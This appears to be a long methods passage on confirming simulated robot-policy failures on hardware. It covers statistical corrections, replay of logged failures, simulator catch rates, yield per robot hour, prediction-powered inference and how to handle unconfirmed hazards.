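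Testing more candidates creates more chances for a false confirmation. If 20 candidates are all harmless and each has a 5% chance of being wrongly confirmed as a failure, at least one will be confirmed 64% of the time. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted 5% error equally among the tests, which leaves 0.25% for each of the 20 candidates. *Holm's method* also requires the strongest result to meet 0.25%, but loosens the threshold each time a candidate passes, to 5%/19 for the next strongest, then 5%/18, and so on. It still keeps the overall risk of a false confirmation below 5%.

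AnyRank extends this idea to sequential tests. It ranks policies by comparing every pair, and when it settles a comparison, it passes that pair's share of the allowed error to the undecided ones. In recorded evaluations of four policies, it needed about half as many hardware runs as a sequential Bonferroni correction. Simulated results can set the starting shares, and a bad simulator wastes runs but does not raise the risk of a wrong ranking. So far, simulation has saved few hardware runs. In a towel-folding task with an accurate video model, it cut the total from 204 to 195.

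To adapt AnyRank to candidate failures, the tester would compare each candidate only with its own control. Twenty candidates would require 20 comparisons instead of the 780 possible among all 40 scenarios. With equal starting shares, the first candidate to pass needs an N-SCORE value of 400, and the last needs 20. The tester must fix the starting shares before the first run.

The table below shows three ways to divide 200 candidate runs, assuming that the policy fails 10% of the time in ordinary scenarios. Each keeps the risk of one or more false confirmations below 5%. For the last column, the policy fails 90% of the time in half the candidates and 10% of the time in the other half.

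| Design | Failures needed | Chance of confirming a 50% failure rate | Chance of confirming a 70% failure rate | 95% margin on the candidates' average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 candidates, 5 runs each | 4 of 5 | 19% | 53% | ±13 points |
| 20 candidates, 10 runs each | 5 of 10 | 62% | 95% | ±18 points |
| 10 candidates, 20 runs each | 7 of 20 | 94% | Over 99% | ±25 points |

A developer who wants to repair particular failures should favour more repeats of each candidate, since repeats make it easier to confirm. One who wants to know how far to trust the search as a whole should favour more candidates, although each new scene takes time to build.

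### Why repeats do not count as new scenarios

Runs of the same scenario tend to have the same outcome. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran two shirt-folding policies five times from each of five layouts. All the failures came from two of the layouts, where the policies succeeded in 3 and 5 of 10 runs. Another 50 runs from the same five layouts would have shown little about how the policies would perform from a sixth.

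For C scenarios with m runs each, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative about the average failure rate is

n_eff = Cm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where ρ measures how alike the runs of one scenario are. It is 0 if the scenario makes no difference and 1 if every scenario always fails or always succeeds. If half of 20 candidates fail 90% of the time and half 10%, ρ is 0.64, and 200 runs are worth only about 30 independent ones. Treating them as 200 would give a margin of 7 points when the true margin is 18.

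*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* applies the same reasoning to claims about unfamiliar objects, where the number of objects matters, not the number of runs. *HolidayFactory 1.0* notes that statistical corrections for clustered data can be unreliable with few clusters. For a reproduction rate, it is simpler to reduce each candidate to a single result, confirmed or not, and calculate the interval from those results. Candidates that share a cause are not independent either, so the tester should remove duplicates before choosing which to test.

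### An example with 20 candidates

Suppose a search returns several hundred candidates. The team removes duplicates, draws 20 at random, and pairs each with a control that has a random layout. A pilot suggests that the policy fails about 10% of ordinary runs, so the team runs each scenario 10 times and requires at least 5 failures. At a 10% failure rate, a scenario would meet this criterion by chance 0.16% of the time, which is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.25%.

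The plan requires 400 runs. Each day for five days, the team runs one bundle per candidate, consisting of two candidate runs and two control runs in random order. At three minutes per run, including the reset, this takes four hours a day. The team changes the order of the bundles each day so that no candidate always runs last, on worn finger pads.

At the end, 11 of the 20 candidates and one of the 20 controls have failed at least five times. The reproduction rate is 55% (95% interval 34% to 74%), compared with 5% (1% to 24%) for the controls, so the search found failures far more often than random selection would.

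The controls also test the assumption behind the criterion. If they had failed 20% of their runs instead of 10%, a scenario with that failure rate would reach five failures 3.3% of the time. The team could then expect one false confirmation for about every 30 harmless candidates. In that case, it should rerun the weaker of the 11, counting only the new runs, before spending money on repairs.

Simulated runs can also narrow the uncertainty about a policy's average success through *prediction-powered inference*. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* and needed 20% to 25% fewer hardware trials.

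### Not confirmed is not the same as refuted

The nine candidates in the example that missed the criterion are not necessarily false alarms. One that failed 4 of 10 runs has an interval of 17% to 69%, so its true failure rate could well be above half. Holm's method would not confirm it either. With 11 candidates already confirmed, the next needs a p-value of at most 5%/9, or about 0.6%. This candidate's p-value is 1.3%, the probability that an ordinary scenario would fail at least 4 of 10 runs.

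Snyder, Hancock and colleagues had the same difficulty with Octo, a VLA that had to put a carrot on a plate. When they doubled the share of runs with distracting objects on the counter from 20% to 40%, Octo's success rate fell from 68% to 59%, with 100 runs at each setting. They could not tell from any of their tests whether the difference was real. If those were the true rates, even a nearly ideal test would need about 500 runs at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They warn that an inconclusive result does not show that the distracting objects are harmless.

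To *refute* a candidate, the tester must show that its failure rate is below a level that would matter, chosen before the trials. If that level is 20%, 14 runs without a failure are enough, because a policy that fails 20% of the time would do that less than 5% of the time. A plan that allows one failure needs 22 runs. In the example, a candidate with no failures in 10 runs could still have a failure rate as high as 26%, so the team cannot refute it yet. The team could plan from the start to give such candidates four more runs and refute any that still have no failures.

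Every candidate is therefore confirmed, refuted or unresolved, and the team should report all three counts. If 11 of the 20 candidates are confirmed, two are refuted and seven are unresolved, the 55% reproduction rate is correct for the chosen criterion. But the team should not report that the simulator was wrong about the other 45%, because the team has shown that only for the two refuted candidates.

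## Finding real failures that the simulator misses

Testing candidate failures on hardware can only show which simulated failures are real, because every candidate has already failed in simulation. A developer could confirm 20 out of 20 candidates and still not know which failures the simulator misses. The counts worked out earlier for SO-101 Bench imply that simulation showed only 61% of the robot's failures.

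To find missed failures, the developer has to start with failures on the robot and check whether they also happen in simulation. Real failures can come from deployment, routine tests, or the control runs in a confirmation trial. In the earlier example with 20 candidates, 200 control runs at a 10% failure rate would supply about 20 real failures found independently of the simulator. The *catch rate* is the share of real failures that simulation reproduces.

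### Rebuilding a logged failure

The reverse test has four steps:

1. Log the real run, including camera images, joint positions, commands, timestamps, the policy version and, if possible, the policy's random draws.
2. Rebuild the starting state in simulation, with measured object positions, masses and friction.
3. Replay the recorded commands without the policy.
4. Run the policy in closed loop, so that it chooses its own actions from rendered images, and repeat this with many random seeds.

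Nobody knows in advance which run will fail, so the robot has to log all of them. *JoyAI-Sim* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) records the robot's state, camera views and actions 30 times per second. Its simulator accepts the same command messages as the robot, so sending the recorded messages to a different address replays the run in simulation.

Software can do some of the work of rebuilding a real scene in simulation. In *Recova* (2026), a coding agent builds a MuJoCo scene and adjusts object positions and contact settings until a replayed recording matches the real camera views. When investigating a failure, the agent should fit the contact settings to other recordings from the same workspace. If it fits them to the failed run, the replay will match partly because of the fitting.

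### What the replays imply

| Replayed commands | Policy in closed loop | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fail as on the robot | Fails as on the robot | The simulator can produce the failure, but the search did not try this scenario |
| Fail as on the robot | Succeeds | The policy acts differently in simulation because of the images, timing or chance |
| Succeed | Succeeds | The simulated dynamics or the starting state are wrong |
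| Succeed | Fails | The simulated failure probably has a different cause |

Suppose the can slips out of the real gripper, but reaches the basket when the same commands are replayed in the simulator. The simulated friction may be too high, or the simulated can may start a few millimetres from where the real one stood. If it is safe, the tester should also replay the commands on the robot a few times, because the real can might slip only occasionally.

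When the replay fails but the policy succeeds in closed loop, the tester can run the policy on single images to find out whether the rendering or chance explains the difference. Suppose the real robot reached for a bottle instead of the can. The tester gives the policy the recorded image from just before the mistake 50 times, with new random draws each time, then does the same with the rendered image of that moment. If the policy chooses the bottle 40 times from the real image and twice from the rendered one, the simulator is missing the failure because its images differ from the real ones. If the policy chooses the bottle three times from each, the robot probably had an unlucky draw, and a failure that rare could easily not appear in 20 closed-loop runs.

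Replaying commands tests the simulator's physics only if the failure depended on contact. If the arm reached for the bottle on the real table, the same commands will make it reach for the bottle in any simulator, even one with a bad friction model. Replays of successful runs sometimes fail too, so the tester should replay a few from the same setup for comparison. The tester should also check that the failed run fails at the same moment and in the same way in the simulator as it did on the robot.

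This procedure could help explain some published mismatches. MolmoAct2 often scored zero at stacking real blocks but never scored zero at stacking simulated ones, and an inaccurate simulated arm may be why. If the recorded commands from the failed attempts stacked the blocks in simulation, that would support this explanation; if they failed there too, the images would be a more likely cause. *CoEnv* (2026), in which agents plan for several robot arms in a digital twin, describes a real cube that slipped off a stack and attributes this to a position offset between the twin and the real scene. Replaying the run from both the planned and the measured positions would test that explanation.

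### Generating scenes from one real failure

*Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina et al., 2025) automates part of this process for a mobile robot that tidies tables and packs shelves. The robot plans with a *skill effect model*, a neural network that predicts how an action will change relations between objects, such as whether a capsule is in a cup. After each action, the robot compares the predicted relations with those it observes. A mismatch counts as a failure, and the robot stores what it saw, the action and the result.

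The program then rebuilds the scene and simulates the same action. If the simulated result matches the real one, the program classifies the failure as a wrong prediction by the model. Otherwise, it classifies the failure as a gap between simulation and reality, which the method does not repair.

For a wrong prediction, the program creates 20 similar scenes and uses them to retrain the model. Let r be the relations before the failed action, O the 3D points that the robot's camera recorded, and ξ(S)O the same points after moving each object to the pose given by S. The program draws poses from a distribution proportional to

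Γ(r | ξ(S)O) P(S)

where Γ is the model's estimate of the probability that the relations hold, and P(S) treats all feasible poses as equally likely. If the failed scene had capsules in cups, the cups may move around the table but the capsules should stay in them.

The program then chooses actions whose results the model finds hard to predict. It measures this with the entropy

H = −Σ p ln p

which is 0.69 if the model gives a relation a 50% chance of holding, and 0.06 if it gives it a 99% chance. To find both the poses and the actions, the program uses *Stein variational inference*, which improves all 20 samples together and pushes them apart when they become too similar.

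The simulated scenes are deliberately crude. The program represents each object as a simple shape, such as a solid block, an open box or a drawer, and sizes it from the object's bounding box. It uses preset values for friction and centre of mass for each type of object.

Crude scenes were enough to improve the robot's planning. On a table-organizing task, retraining on 20 targeted examples raised simulated success from 11% to 86% for the best of three models. Adding 2,000 untargeted examples to the original training data gave only 16%. The real robot succeeded about 80% of the time, with 10 trials for each number of objects.

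But the failures Huang and colleagues show are mostly planning mistakes, such as putting a bag of groceries on the ground instead of a table. A simulator can reproduce that mistake even if it models the bag as a box. A simulator with preset friction might not reproduce a can slipping out of a gripper, and the program would then label the slip a simulation gap. Huang and colleagues warn that inaccurate shapes can also lead to the wrong label. They do not report what share of the real failures their simulator reproduced.

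### How many real failures simulators reproduce

No one seems to have published a catch rate based on replaying a robot policy's real failures. Liu and colleagues came close by replaying 100 real runs of a desk-tidying task. In about 90 of them, the objects ended up in the same places as in the real run, but this figure combines successes and failures. If 80 of the real runs had succeeded, the 90 matches could include all 80 successes and only 10 of the 20 failures, or 70 successes and all 20 failures.

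Surrealist, the search tool that ANYbotics used, can also reproduce real drone flights from logs by adjusting the simulated obstacles. It then varies the obstacles to find harder cases. Different obstacle layouts could produce similar flight paths, so a match does not prove that the layout is correct. Khatiri and colleagues left this reconstruction for future work when they adapted the tool to ANYmal.

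The evidence from studies of software bugs is mixed. *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark for automatically repairing robot software, cites earlier work in which simple simulators could reveal most real navigation bugs, but it has not measured whether its own results in simulation hold on hardware. *Avis* (2021) examined 44 reported bugs in how drones handle sensor failures and found that 47% could be reproduced with default environment and hardware settings. Faults in code may be easier to trigger on purpose than weaknesses in a learned policy, so neither result gives the share of policy failures that a simulator would catch.

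The small-car experiment by Stocco and colleagues is an early measurement of what a simulator misses. They tested three driving networks with 19 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, for a total of 285 settings, and ran one simulated lap and one physical lap in each. The outcome was equally severe in 165 settings (58%), worse on the physical car in 76 (27%) and worse in simulation in 44 (15%). The simulated car completed its lap without leaving the track in 86 settings. The physical car left the track in 25 of those 86 (29%), and in 21 of the 25 it could not get back on.

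The physical car failed in 206 of the 285 settings, and the simulator missed about 12% of these failures. It caught the rest in large part because the corruptions made the car fail in most settings, both in simulation and on the real track. The simulator did much worse with changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation. With these changes, the DAVE-2 network completed 7 of 15 laps in simulation but only 1 of 15 on the real track. The results also don't isolate the simulator's effect, because Stocco and colleagues trained separate versions of each network for the simulated and physical cars and ran only one lap per setting.

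### Tuning the physics until the failure appears

Adjusting a simulator's physics until it reproduces a real failure that it missed proves little, because any can will slip if the simulated friction is low enough. A simulator in which every run fails would have a perfect catch rate but would be useless.

In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) tuned a simulator with more safeguards. They had coding agents design small robots from toy-style building bricks and motors to cross obstacles such as steps and gaps, then built the robots by hand. Each robot follows a fixed sequence of motor commands without using sensors, so every physical run replays the simulated commands and rendering cannot cause a mismatch.

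The original simulator used public data about the parts. Fifteen designs crossed their obstacles in that simulator, but none crossed the real course in 44 tries. An agent then requested measurements of the real parts. One type of pin resisted turning with only 4.5 N·mm, compared with 24.5 N·mm in the simulator. The agent also added effects that the simulator lacked, such as joints that pull apart, gears that slip and a power supply that weakens under load. It kept a change only if the change reproduced the outcomes in a training set of filmed runs and worked on a separate validation set.

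The improved simulator correctly predicted 9 of the 10 validation runs, but with so few runs, the 95% interval for its accuracy is 60% to 98%. Of 86 later designs that passed in simulation, 57 crossed the real course. At the hardest level, only 8 of 19 crossed it. These designs were a demanding test of the simulator because the agents had searched for robots that would pass in simulation, which favours designs that benefit from simulator errors.

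Nehme and colleagues also let each agent correct its own copy of the simulator after an individual failure, but with a much weaker check. A correction counted as valid if the failed design then failed in simulation too. In one case, an agent saw a robot's spoked wheels spin against a ridge and lowered the friction of hard plastic from 0.39 to 0.30. A weaker motor or a different weight distribution might have explained the spinning equally well. The team did not check these corrections against other filmed runs. Fourteen of the 18 redesigned robots crossed the real course, but the agents had also watched videos of the original failures, so the corrections may not be why the redesigns succeeded.

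A developer should therefore hold back some logged failures and successes when tuning. Suppose there are 20 of each, and the developer tunes the simulator on 10 of each. If the tuned simulator reproduces 8 of the 10 remaining failures, but the policy also fails in simulation on 7 of the 10 remaining successes, the tuning has mostly made the simulator harder. If the policy fails on only one of those successes, the tuning has probably made the simulator more accurate.

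### Failures that a search cannot reach

Tuning does not help if the cause of a failure is missing from the simulator or from the scenarios that the search covers. Khatiri and colleagues' search on ANYmal varies only stationary obstacles and the robot's waypoints, so it could not find a failure that requires a moving forklift or a wet floor. Some of the drone bugs in *Avis* occurred only in special conditions such as wind or humidity. Another appeared on a new aircraft model, where the sensor-failure code used the wrong interface to send the drone home. A developer can look for such gaps by comparing the conditions in logged failures with the ranges that the search covers.

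The simulator may also lack a sensor or an input. *Understanding Bounding Functions in Safety-Critical UAV Software* (2021) looked at 109 places where drone software limits a value to an allowed range, and could simulate only 64 of them. The simulator had no optical flow, which estimates motion from camera images, and lacked some low-level sensors.

Physics missing from the simulator caused many of the early failures in *RoboBuilder*, where real frames sagged and gears lifted out of position. Liquids and soft materials are an older gap in simulators. One developer in the survey by Afzal and colleagues asked for custom fluids and deformable containers. Some simulators can now model ropes and soft toys, but Huang and colleagues say their method still needs to be tested on liquids and deformable objects. Documented cases of a simulator missing a real failure with cloth, cables or liquids are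 hard to find, perhaps because developers rarely simulate such tasks.

Wear and hardware faults can make a robot fail in a scenario it handled the day before. Stocco and colleagues recharged their car whenever the battery fell below 11.8 volts, because the car drove worse at lower voltages. Nehme and colleagues attribute some of their real failures to parts that came loose and to gears and axles assembled too tightly. A simulation of a perfectly built robot will not show either problem. *EAST* (2026) adds faults to simulated manipulation tasks, which makes it possible to search for their effects. It tested two policies on six RoboTwin tasks but did not test whether the results transfer to hardware.

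Timing faults can be just as hard to see in simulation. *HIFuzz* (2023) describes a bug that disrupted about one in seven take-offs of a real drone system for several months but never appeared in the simulator. It notes that race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first, may occur only in the real world. Even on hardware, a short series of take-offs could easily miss a bug like this. To bring timing faults into simulation, the developer can run the control software on the robot's own computer and add the network delays measured on the robot.

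People may do things that a fixed scene does not include, such as moving the can while the arm is reaching for it or stepping back when the arm approaches. Huang and colleagues' two categories do not cover failures caused by people or other robots. Documented examples of simulators missing such failures are scarce, partly because most robot trials keep people out of reach.

Finally, a simulated run may go wrong and still pass the success check. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) shows two simulated drives that passed because the car stayed in its lane. In one, the car ignored a red light. In the other, it ignored a speed bump and approached solid roadside posts at 50 km/h. The same problem can arise on hardware. When the robot poured ice into a sink and then tipped over the cup, a check based only on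 the ice would have recorded a success. RoboBugBench's check also accepted some fake repairs that its developers had built to get past it. Watching a random sample of successful simulated runs is a simple way to find outcomes that the check should include.

### Choosing simulated successes to test on the robot

A developer can find failures that the simulator misses before deployment by running the physical robot in scenarios that succeeded in simulation, although most of these runs will also succeed if the simulator is reasonably accurate.

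Stocco and colleagues found a way to choose the more promising ones. They ran each network repeatedly on the same image with random parts of the network switched off, and measured uncertainty by the spread of the steering angles. They then split the 86 simulated successes at the median uncertainty of all simulated runs.

| Uncertainty in simulation | Settings | Failures on the physical car |
|---|---|---|
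| Above the median | 42 | 21 (50%) |
| Below the median | 44 | 4 (9%) |

Testing only the 42 uncertain settings would have found 21 of the 25 missed failures with about half the physical runs. A similar measure for a VLA might be how much its actions vary when it uses new random numbers, but this would need its own test. Uncertainty in simulation also can't be used to predict failures from causes the simulator doesn't model, such as a loose gripper finger.

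Simulated failures that don't recur on hardware can also help testers decide where to look for real failures the simulator misses. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026), field flights reproduced four of six drone faults found in simulation. The other two did not recur because the simulator handled emergency actions and geofences (virtual boundaries a drone must not cross) differently from the real system. A simulator that produces false failures near a geofence may well produce false successes there too, so it is worth testing some of the simulated successes from the same situations on hardware.

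Such targeted runs find more failures, but they would give a misleading estimate of how often simulated successes fail on the robot. If a team has time for 40 runs, it could choose 20 simulated successes at random and 20 by uncertainty or known simulator errors. It should use only the random 20 to estimate that rate.

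## Discounting the value of simulated search by its confirmed yield

Confirming candidate failures takes robot time that a team could use for ordinary physical tests. A simulated search is worthwhile only if it reveals more real failures, or more serious ones, than those tests would have found in the same time. The *yield* of a method is the number of distinct confirmed failures it produces per robot hour, including time spent resetting the scene.

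### Why a count of simulated failures is not enough

A long list of simulated failures may contain few weaknesses in the policy, because some failures come from the simulator and others from chance. In the RoboTwin audit by Zhou and colleagues, 27% of LingBot-VA's failures contained a contact artifact. When the team reran 675 of the scenes on different graphics processors and with slightly different software, 46 outcomes changed. The policy failed only about 8% of runs on these tasks, so roughly four in ten failures from one pass must have been successes in the other.

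Many entries may also share a cause. *Fuzz testing*, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs to make it crash, has the same problem. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) examined about 57,000 inputs that crashed one program, each counted as unique under a common rule. The researchers ran every input on 812 versions of the program. If the same fix stopped several inputs from crashing it, they attributed those inputs to the same bug. Nearly all the inputs came from nine bugs, and three of those bugs accounted for 98% of them. The number of crashing inputs in a run was only weakly related to the number of bugs found.

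The reproduction rates in earlier sections range from about 30%, implied by SimFoundry's dish-stacking results, to 95% for Sohail and colleagues' rover. *Software Engineering for Robotics* (2024), a workshop report, is therefore too general when it describes faults found in simulation as unlikely to occur in the field. A count of simulated failures means little without a reproduction rate for the same simulator and kind of task.

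### Cost per confirmed failure

Suppose a search returns 50 candidates, of which 15 are real. The robot fails about half the time in those 15 and 10% of the time in the other 35, as it does in most ordinary scenarios. The team runs each candidate 20 times. If the team classifies every candidate correctly, confirmation takes 1,000 trials, or about 67 per confirmed failure. At three minutes per trial, that takes 50 hours and yields 0.3 confirmed failures per hour.

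With n trials per candidate and a reproduction rate r, each confirmed failure takes an average of n/r trials, here 20/0.3, or about 67. Screening the candidates first lowers this number by raising r. If a screen keeps 12 real and 8 false candidates, r rises to 0.6 and the team needs only 400 trials, or about 33 per confirmed failure, but the screen also discards three real failures.

Real trials sometimes give wrong results, and the effect of these errors depends mainly on how often the robot fails in the real scenarios. The table gives the expected results for all 50 candidates without the screen.

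| Failure rate in the 15 real scenarios | Failures needed to confirm | Real candidates confirmed | False candidates confirmed | Trials per real failure confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect classification | | 15 | 0 | 67 |
| 50% | 7 of 20 | 14.1 | 0.1 | 71 |
| 30% | 7 of 20 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 170 |
| 30% | 4 of 20 | 13.4 | 4.7 | 75 |

In the last row, the team would report about 18 confirmed failures at 55 trials each. A quarter of them would be false, yet the result would look better than perfect classification. A team can always raise its apparent yield by loosening the criterion, so it should report the criterion with the yield.

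### Subtracting what ordinary tests would have found

Suppose 4% of randomly drawn scenarios are real failures of the same severity. Running 50 random scenarios 20 times each would confirm two of them, at 500 trials per confirmed failure. A more efficient random test would run 300 scenarios once and repeat only the 35 or so that fail. This also takes about 1,000 trials but confirms six failures, at 167 trials each, so it is a fairer baseline for the search. The search's 15 confirmed failures are therefore nine more than random testing would have produced in the same hours.

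The baseline also changes the assessment of the screen. After confirming 12 failures in 400 trials, the team can run the other 600 on random scenarios and expect to find three or four more failures. That makes up for the three that the screen lost, and the random trials can also find failures that the simulator misses.

An experienced tester may do even better for a while. If four of ten hand-picked scenarios are real failures, each real failure takes 50 trials to find, fewer than in the unscreened search.

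When only a few things vary, a team may not need a simulator. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested a fine-tuned π0 on a real arm at nearly every reachable combination of object position, table height and camera view. Three tasks took 2,331 trials of about a minute each, including the reset, or about 39 hours. They then used these results to compare choosing 100 trials at random with methods that fitted a model to the results so far and chose the scenario expected to improve the model most. Random choice was a strong baseline, but the model-based methods typically predicted the policy's scores across all the combinations equally well with 20 to 40 fewer trials. The aim was to map performance, so the study doesn't show how many more failures a team would find this way.

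### Distinct causes, severity and exposure

A search that keeps varying its worst scenarios tends to find many versions of one weakness. If the 15 confirmed failures have five causes and the six from random testing have four, the search takes 200 trials per cause and random testing takes 250, so the search loses most of its advantage. Grouping duplicates before the trials avoids much of this repetition. The screen also looks better when measured in trials per cause. If its 12 real survivors still cover all five causes, it has lost nothing important and needs 80 trials per cause.

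Fuzz testers can group failures by the fix that removes them. This is harder with a learned policy, because retraining changes its behaviour in many scenarios at once.

Even distinct failures are not equally valuable. *UNIFUZZ* (2020), a platform for comparing fuzz-testing tools, warns against treating two tools as equal because they find the same number of bugs, if one tool's bugs are rarer or more dangerous. It also counts computing cost, which robot hours leave out. To allow for danger and frequency, a team can give each cause j a weight

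w_j = e_j p_j c_j

where e_j is how many times the situation arises in 1,000 tasks, p_j is the policy's failure rate there, and c_j is the harm from one failure. Suppose knocking over an empty can does one unit of harm, and the situation arises 30 times in 1,000 tasks. With a failure rate of 50%, the weight is 15. A failure that brings a knife into contact with a hand might do 1,000 units of harm but arise once in 10,000 tasks. At the same failure rate its weight is 50, although it happens 300 times less often. Nobody knows exactly how common a household scene is, so the team should try a range of values. Here the order reverses if the knife scene is a quarter as common as assumed.

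The discounted value of a search is then

V = Σ_j r_j w_j − B

where r_j is the probability that cause j is real on the robot, and B is the total weight of the causes that the baseline would have found in the same hours. Before any trials, r_j is the reproduction rate from earlier searches of the same kind. After perfect trials it is 1 or 0. With equal weights of 1, the unscreened search in the example has a value of 5 − 4 = 1. It returned 50 simulated failures, and its 50 hours on the robot produced one more distinct failure than random testing would have.

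The reproduction rate is often the least certain number in this calculation. If the team stops after testing ten of the 50 candidates and has confirmed three, the estimate is still 30%, but its 95% interval runs from 11% to 60%, so each confirmed failure could take from 33 to 185 trials. At the upper end, the search is worse than random testing, which takes 167. Testing all 50 narrows the range to 46 to 105 trials for future searches of the same kind, provided that the policy, simulator and tasks stay similar.

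### Prediction-powered inference

Setting the baseline requires knowing how often the policy fails in ordinary scenarios, which also takes robot time. Badithela and colleagues reduce that time with *prediction-powered inference*, which corrects a large number of simulated runs with a small number of paired ones. If f is the simulated score in a scenario and Y the real one, the estimated average is

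μ̂ = (1/N) Σ f_i + (1/n) Σ (Y_j − f_j)

The first sum covers N simulated runs, and the second covers n separate scenarios that the team also ran on the robot. The second term, called the *rectifier*, is the simulation's average error.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 55% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 20 paired scenarios, it succeeds 12 times in simulation and 14 times on the robot. The rectifier is 0.70 − 0.60, or 10 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 55% to 65%. This is lower than the 70% from the robot trials alone because those 20 scenarios were a little easier than average in simulation.

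The variance of the estimate is approximately

σ²_f/N + σ²_(Y−f)/n

compared with σ²_Y/n for robot trials alone. More simulation shrinks the first term only, so the method helps only if the difference Y − f varies less than Y itself. Badithela and colleagues tested this on pick-and-place tasks with about 120 real objects, most of them toy kitchen items, using 60 paired evaluations at a time.

| Policy | Correlation of simulated and real scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of the difference | Hardware trials saved |
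|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

Given the variances, the saving for the diffusion policy could be at most 48%. The actual saving is smaller, probably because the team used intervals that remain valid for small samples. In the last row, the robot's average score was 98%, so there was almost no variation for simulation to predict.

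The additional simulated objects also came from a different collection, because no large set of real objects with matching 3D models exists. With four starting positions, π0 scored 82% on the models of the real objects and 77% on the additional ones. The formula includes that gap in the estimate, which is a mistake if the additional objects are simply harder.

*Beyond Binary Success: A Diagnostic Meta-Evaluation Framework for Fine-Grained Manipulation* (He-Yang Xu, Pengyuan Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more striking gain. The team had π0.5 grasp a letter-shaped block and estimated its success rate three times, from 20 paired runs each time. Robot trials alone gave 75%, 55% and 75%. Adding 1,000 simulated runs changed these to 70%, 66% and 71%, and 300 further robot trials gave 65%. But simulation and robot disagreed in 19 of the 60 paired runs, so the difference between them had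 a higher variance (0.31) than the real outcomes (0.22). By Badithela and colleagues' rule, simulation should not have helped, and the three estimates probably agreed so closely by luck. Averaging many simulated runs per scenario, as Badithela and colleagues did, would make the method more useful.

Later methods relax some of these requirements. *X4Val* (2026) trains a neural network to predict real results, so that simulated runs without a real counterpart can also reduce the variance. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) gives more weight to a real trial when simulators predict with high confidence whether its score will be above or below the running average.

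### Why the guarantee does not cover a search's candidates

Badithela and colleagues' guarantee assumes that all scenarios come independently from one distribution and that the team picks at random which of them to run on the robot, but a search breaks both conditions.

Suppose a team uses 20 of a search's candidates as its paired scenarios. All 20 failed in simulation, but the physical robot succeeds in 12 of them, so the rectifier is 60 points. If the policy succeeds in 90% of random simulated runs, the formula adds 60 points to that and gives a success rate of 150%. This happens because the candidates include false failures but no missed failures. The rectifier therefore measures the simulator's error in only one direction, and in the scenarios where that error is likely to be largest.

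Weighting can correct for a search that oversamples likely failures if the search draws scenarios at random with known probabilities. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned risk score to favour scenarios in which a policy is likely to fail, but gives every scenario some chance of selection. If P(x) is the probability of scenario x in ordinary use and q(x) is its probability under the search, each result gets the weight P(x)/q(x). A scenario that makes up 0.1% of ordinary use and 2% of the search's draws gets a weight of 1/20.

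Most searches can't use this correction, because they keep only the worst scenarios and give all others zero probability. Even when q is never zero, a scenario that the search rarely draws can get a weight so large that it dominates the average. It is simpler to run two sets of physical trials, one on random scenarios to estimate the policy's average performance and one on the search's candidates to estimate the reproduction rate.

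### Acting on failures that nobody has confirmed

A team may leave a candidate unconfirmed because it lacks time or because the test would be too dangerous. Published safety tests also often stop before confirming candidates on hardware. *EAST*, for example, leaves physical trials to future work and lists contact forces, sensing, controller timing and the consequences of a failure as things that could differ on hardware.

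One view is that a severe hazard justifies precautions before anyone has confirmed it. The opposing view is that acting on unconfirmed failures wastes effort and erodes trust in the search. Experience with software supports the second view. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) lists reasons why programmers ignore automatic warnings about their code, including false alarms and bugs that are possible in theory but never occur in practice. Google deploys only analysis tools with low false-positive rates. Robot engineers who spend a week on a simulator artifact may well start to ignore the failures a search reports.

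Which view is right depends on the costs. Suppose a precaution costs A, which is wasted if the alarm is false, and ignoring a real failure costs L. Without a test, the precaution is worthwhile if

r > A/L

Suppose r is 30% and A is 10 hours of work. If the robot knocks over cans, the loss from ignoring a real failure might be 20 hours, so the work is justified only if r exceeds 50%. If the robot swings a knife towards someone, the loss might be equivalent to 5,000 hours, and an r of 0.2% is enough. The table shows the expected loss in hours for each option, including running 20 trials first, which takes an hour and misses 6% of real failures.

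| | Ignore | Take the precaution now | Test, then act if confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knocked-over can | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Knife | 1,500 | 10 | 90 |

The can is worth testing before taking precautions. Waiting for confirmation is a mistake for the knife, even though the trials are inexpensive and fairly accurate, because a 6% chance of dismissing a real hazard is worse than taking the precaution. The uncertainty in r hardly matters here, since the precaution remains the best choice for the knife at any r between 11% and 60%.

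The formula treats each alarm separately, but trust depends on all of them together. Fifty precautions at 10 hours each would take 500 hours, and 35 of them would be unnecessary. A team can limit the damage by acting early only on severe hazards, labelling them as unconfirmed, and choosing precautions that are easy to reverse, such as keeping knives out of reach. These unconfirmed hazards should not count towards the yield.

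### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures may have looked in the wrong places, or used a simulator that cannot produce the failure. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that its policy has a serious weakness, and that its search would reveal such a weakness 40% of the time. After a search without failures, the chance of a serious weakness is still (0.5 × 0.6)/(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5), or 38%. If the search would reveal the weakness 90% of the time, the chance falls to 9%. How much a search without failures should reassure the team therefore depends on the evidence that the search and the simulator would have caught the problem.

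Simulated successes often fail to carry over to hardware, as 45% did in Hickok's paired trials. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work with physical systems, notes that researchers rarely measure whether an individual simulated pass transfers. In one case it cites, programs for eight tasks failed 8 of 80 runs in rebuilt simulated scenes and 18 of 80 on the real robot.

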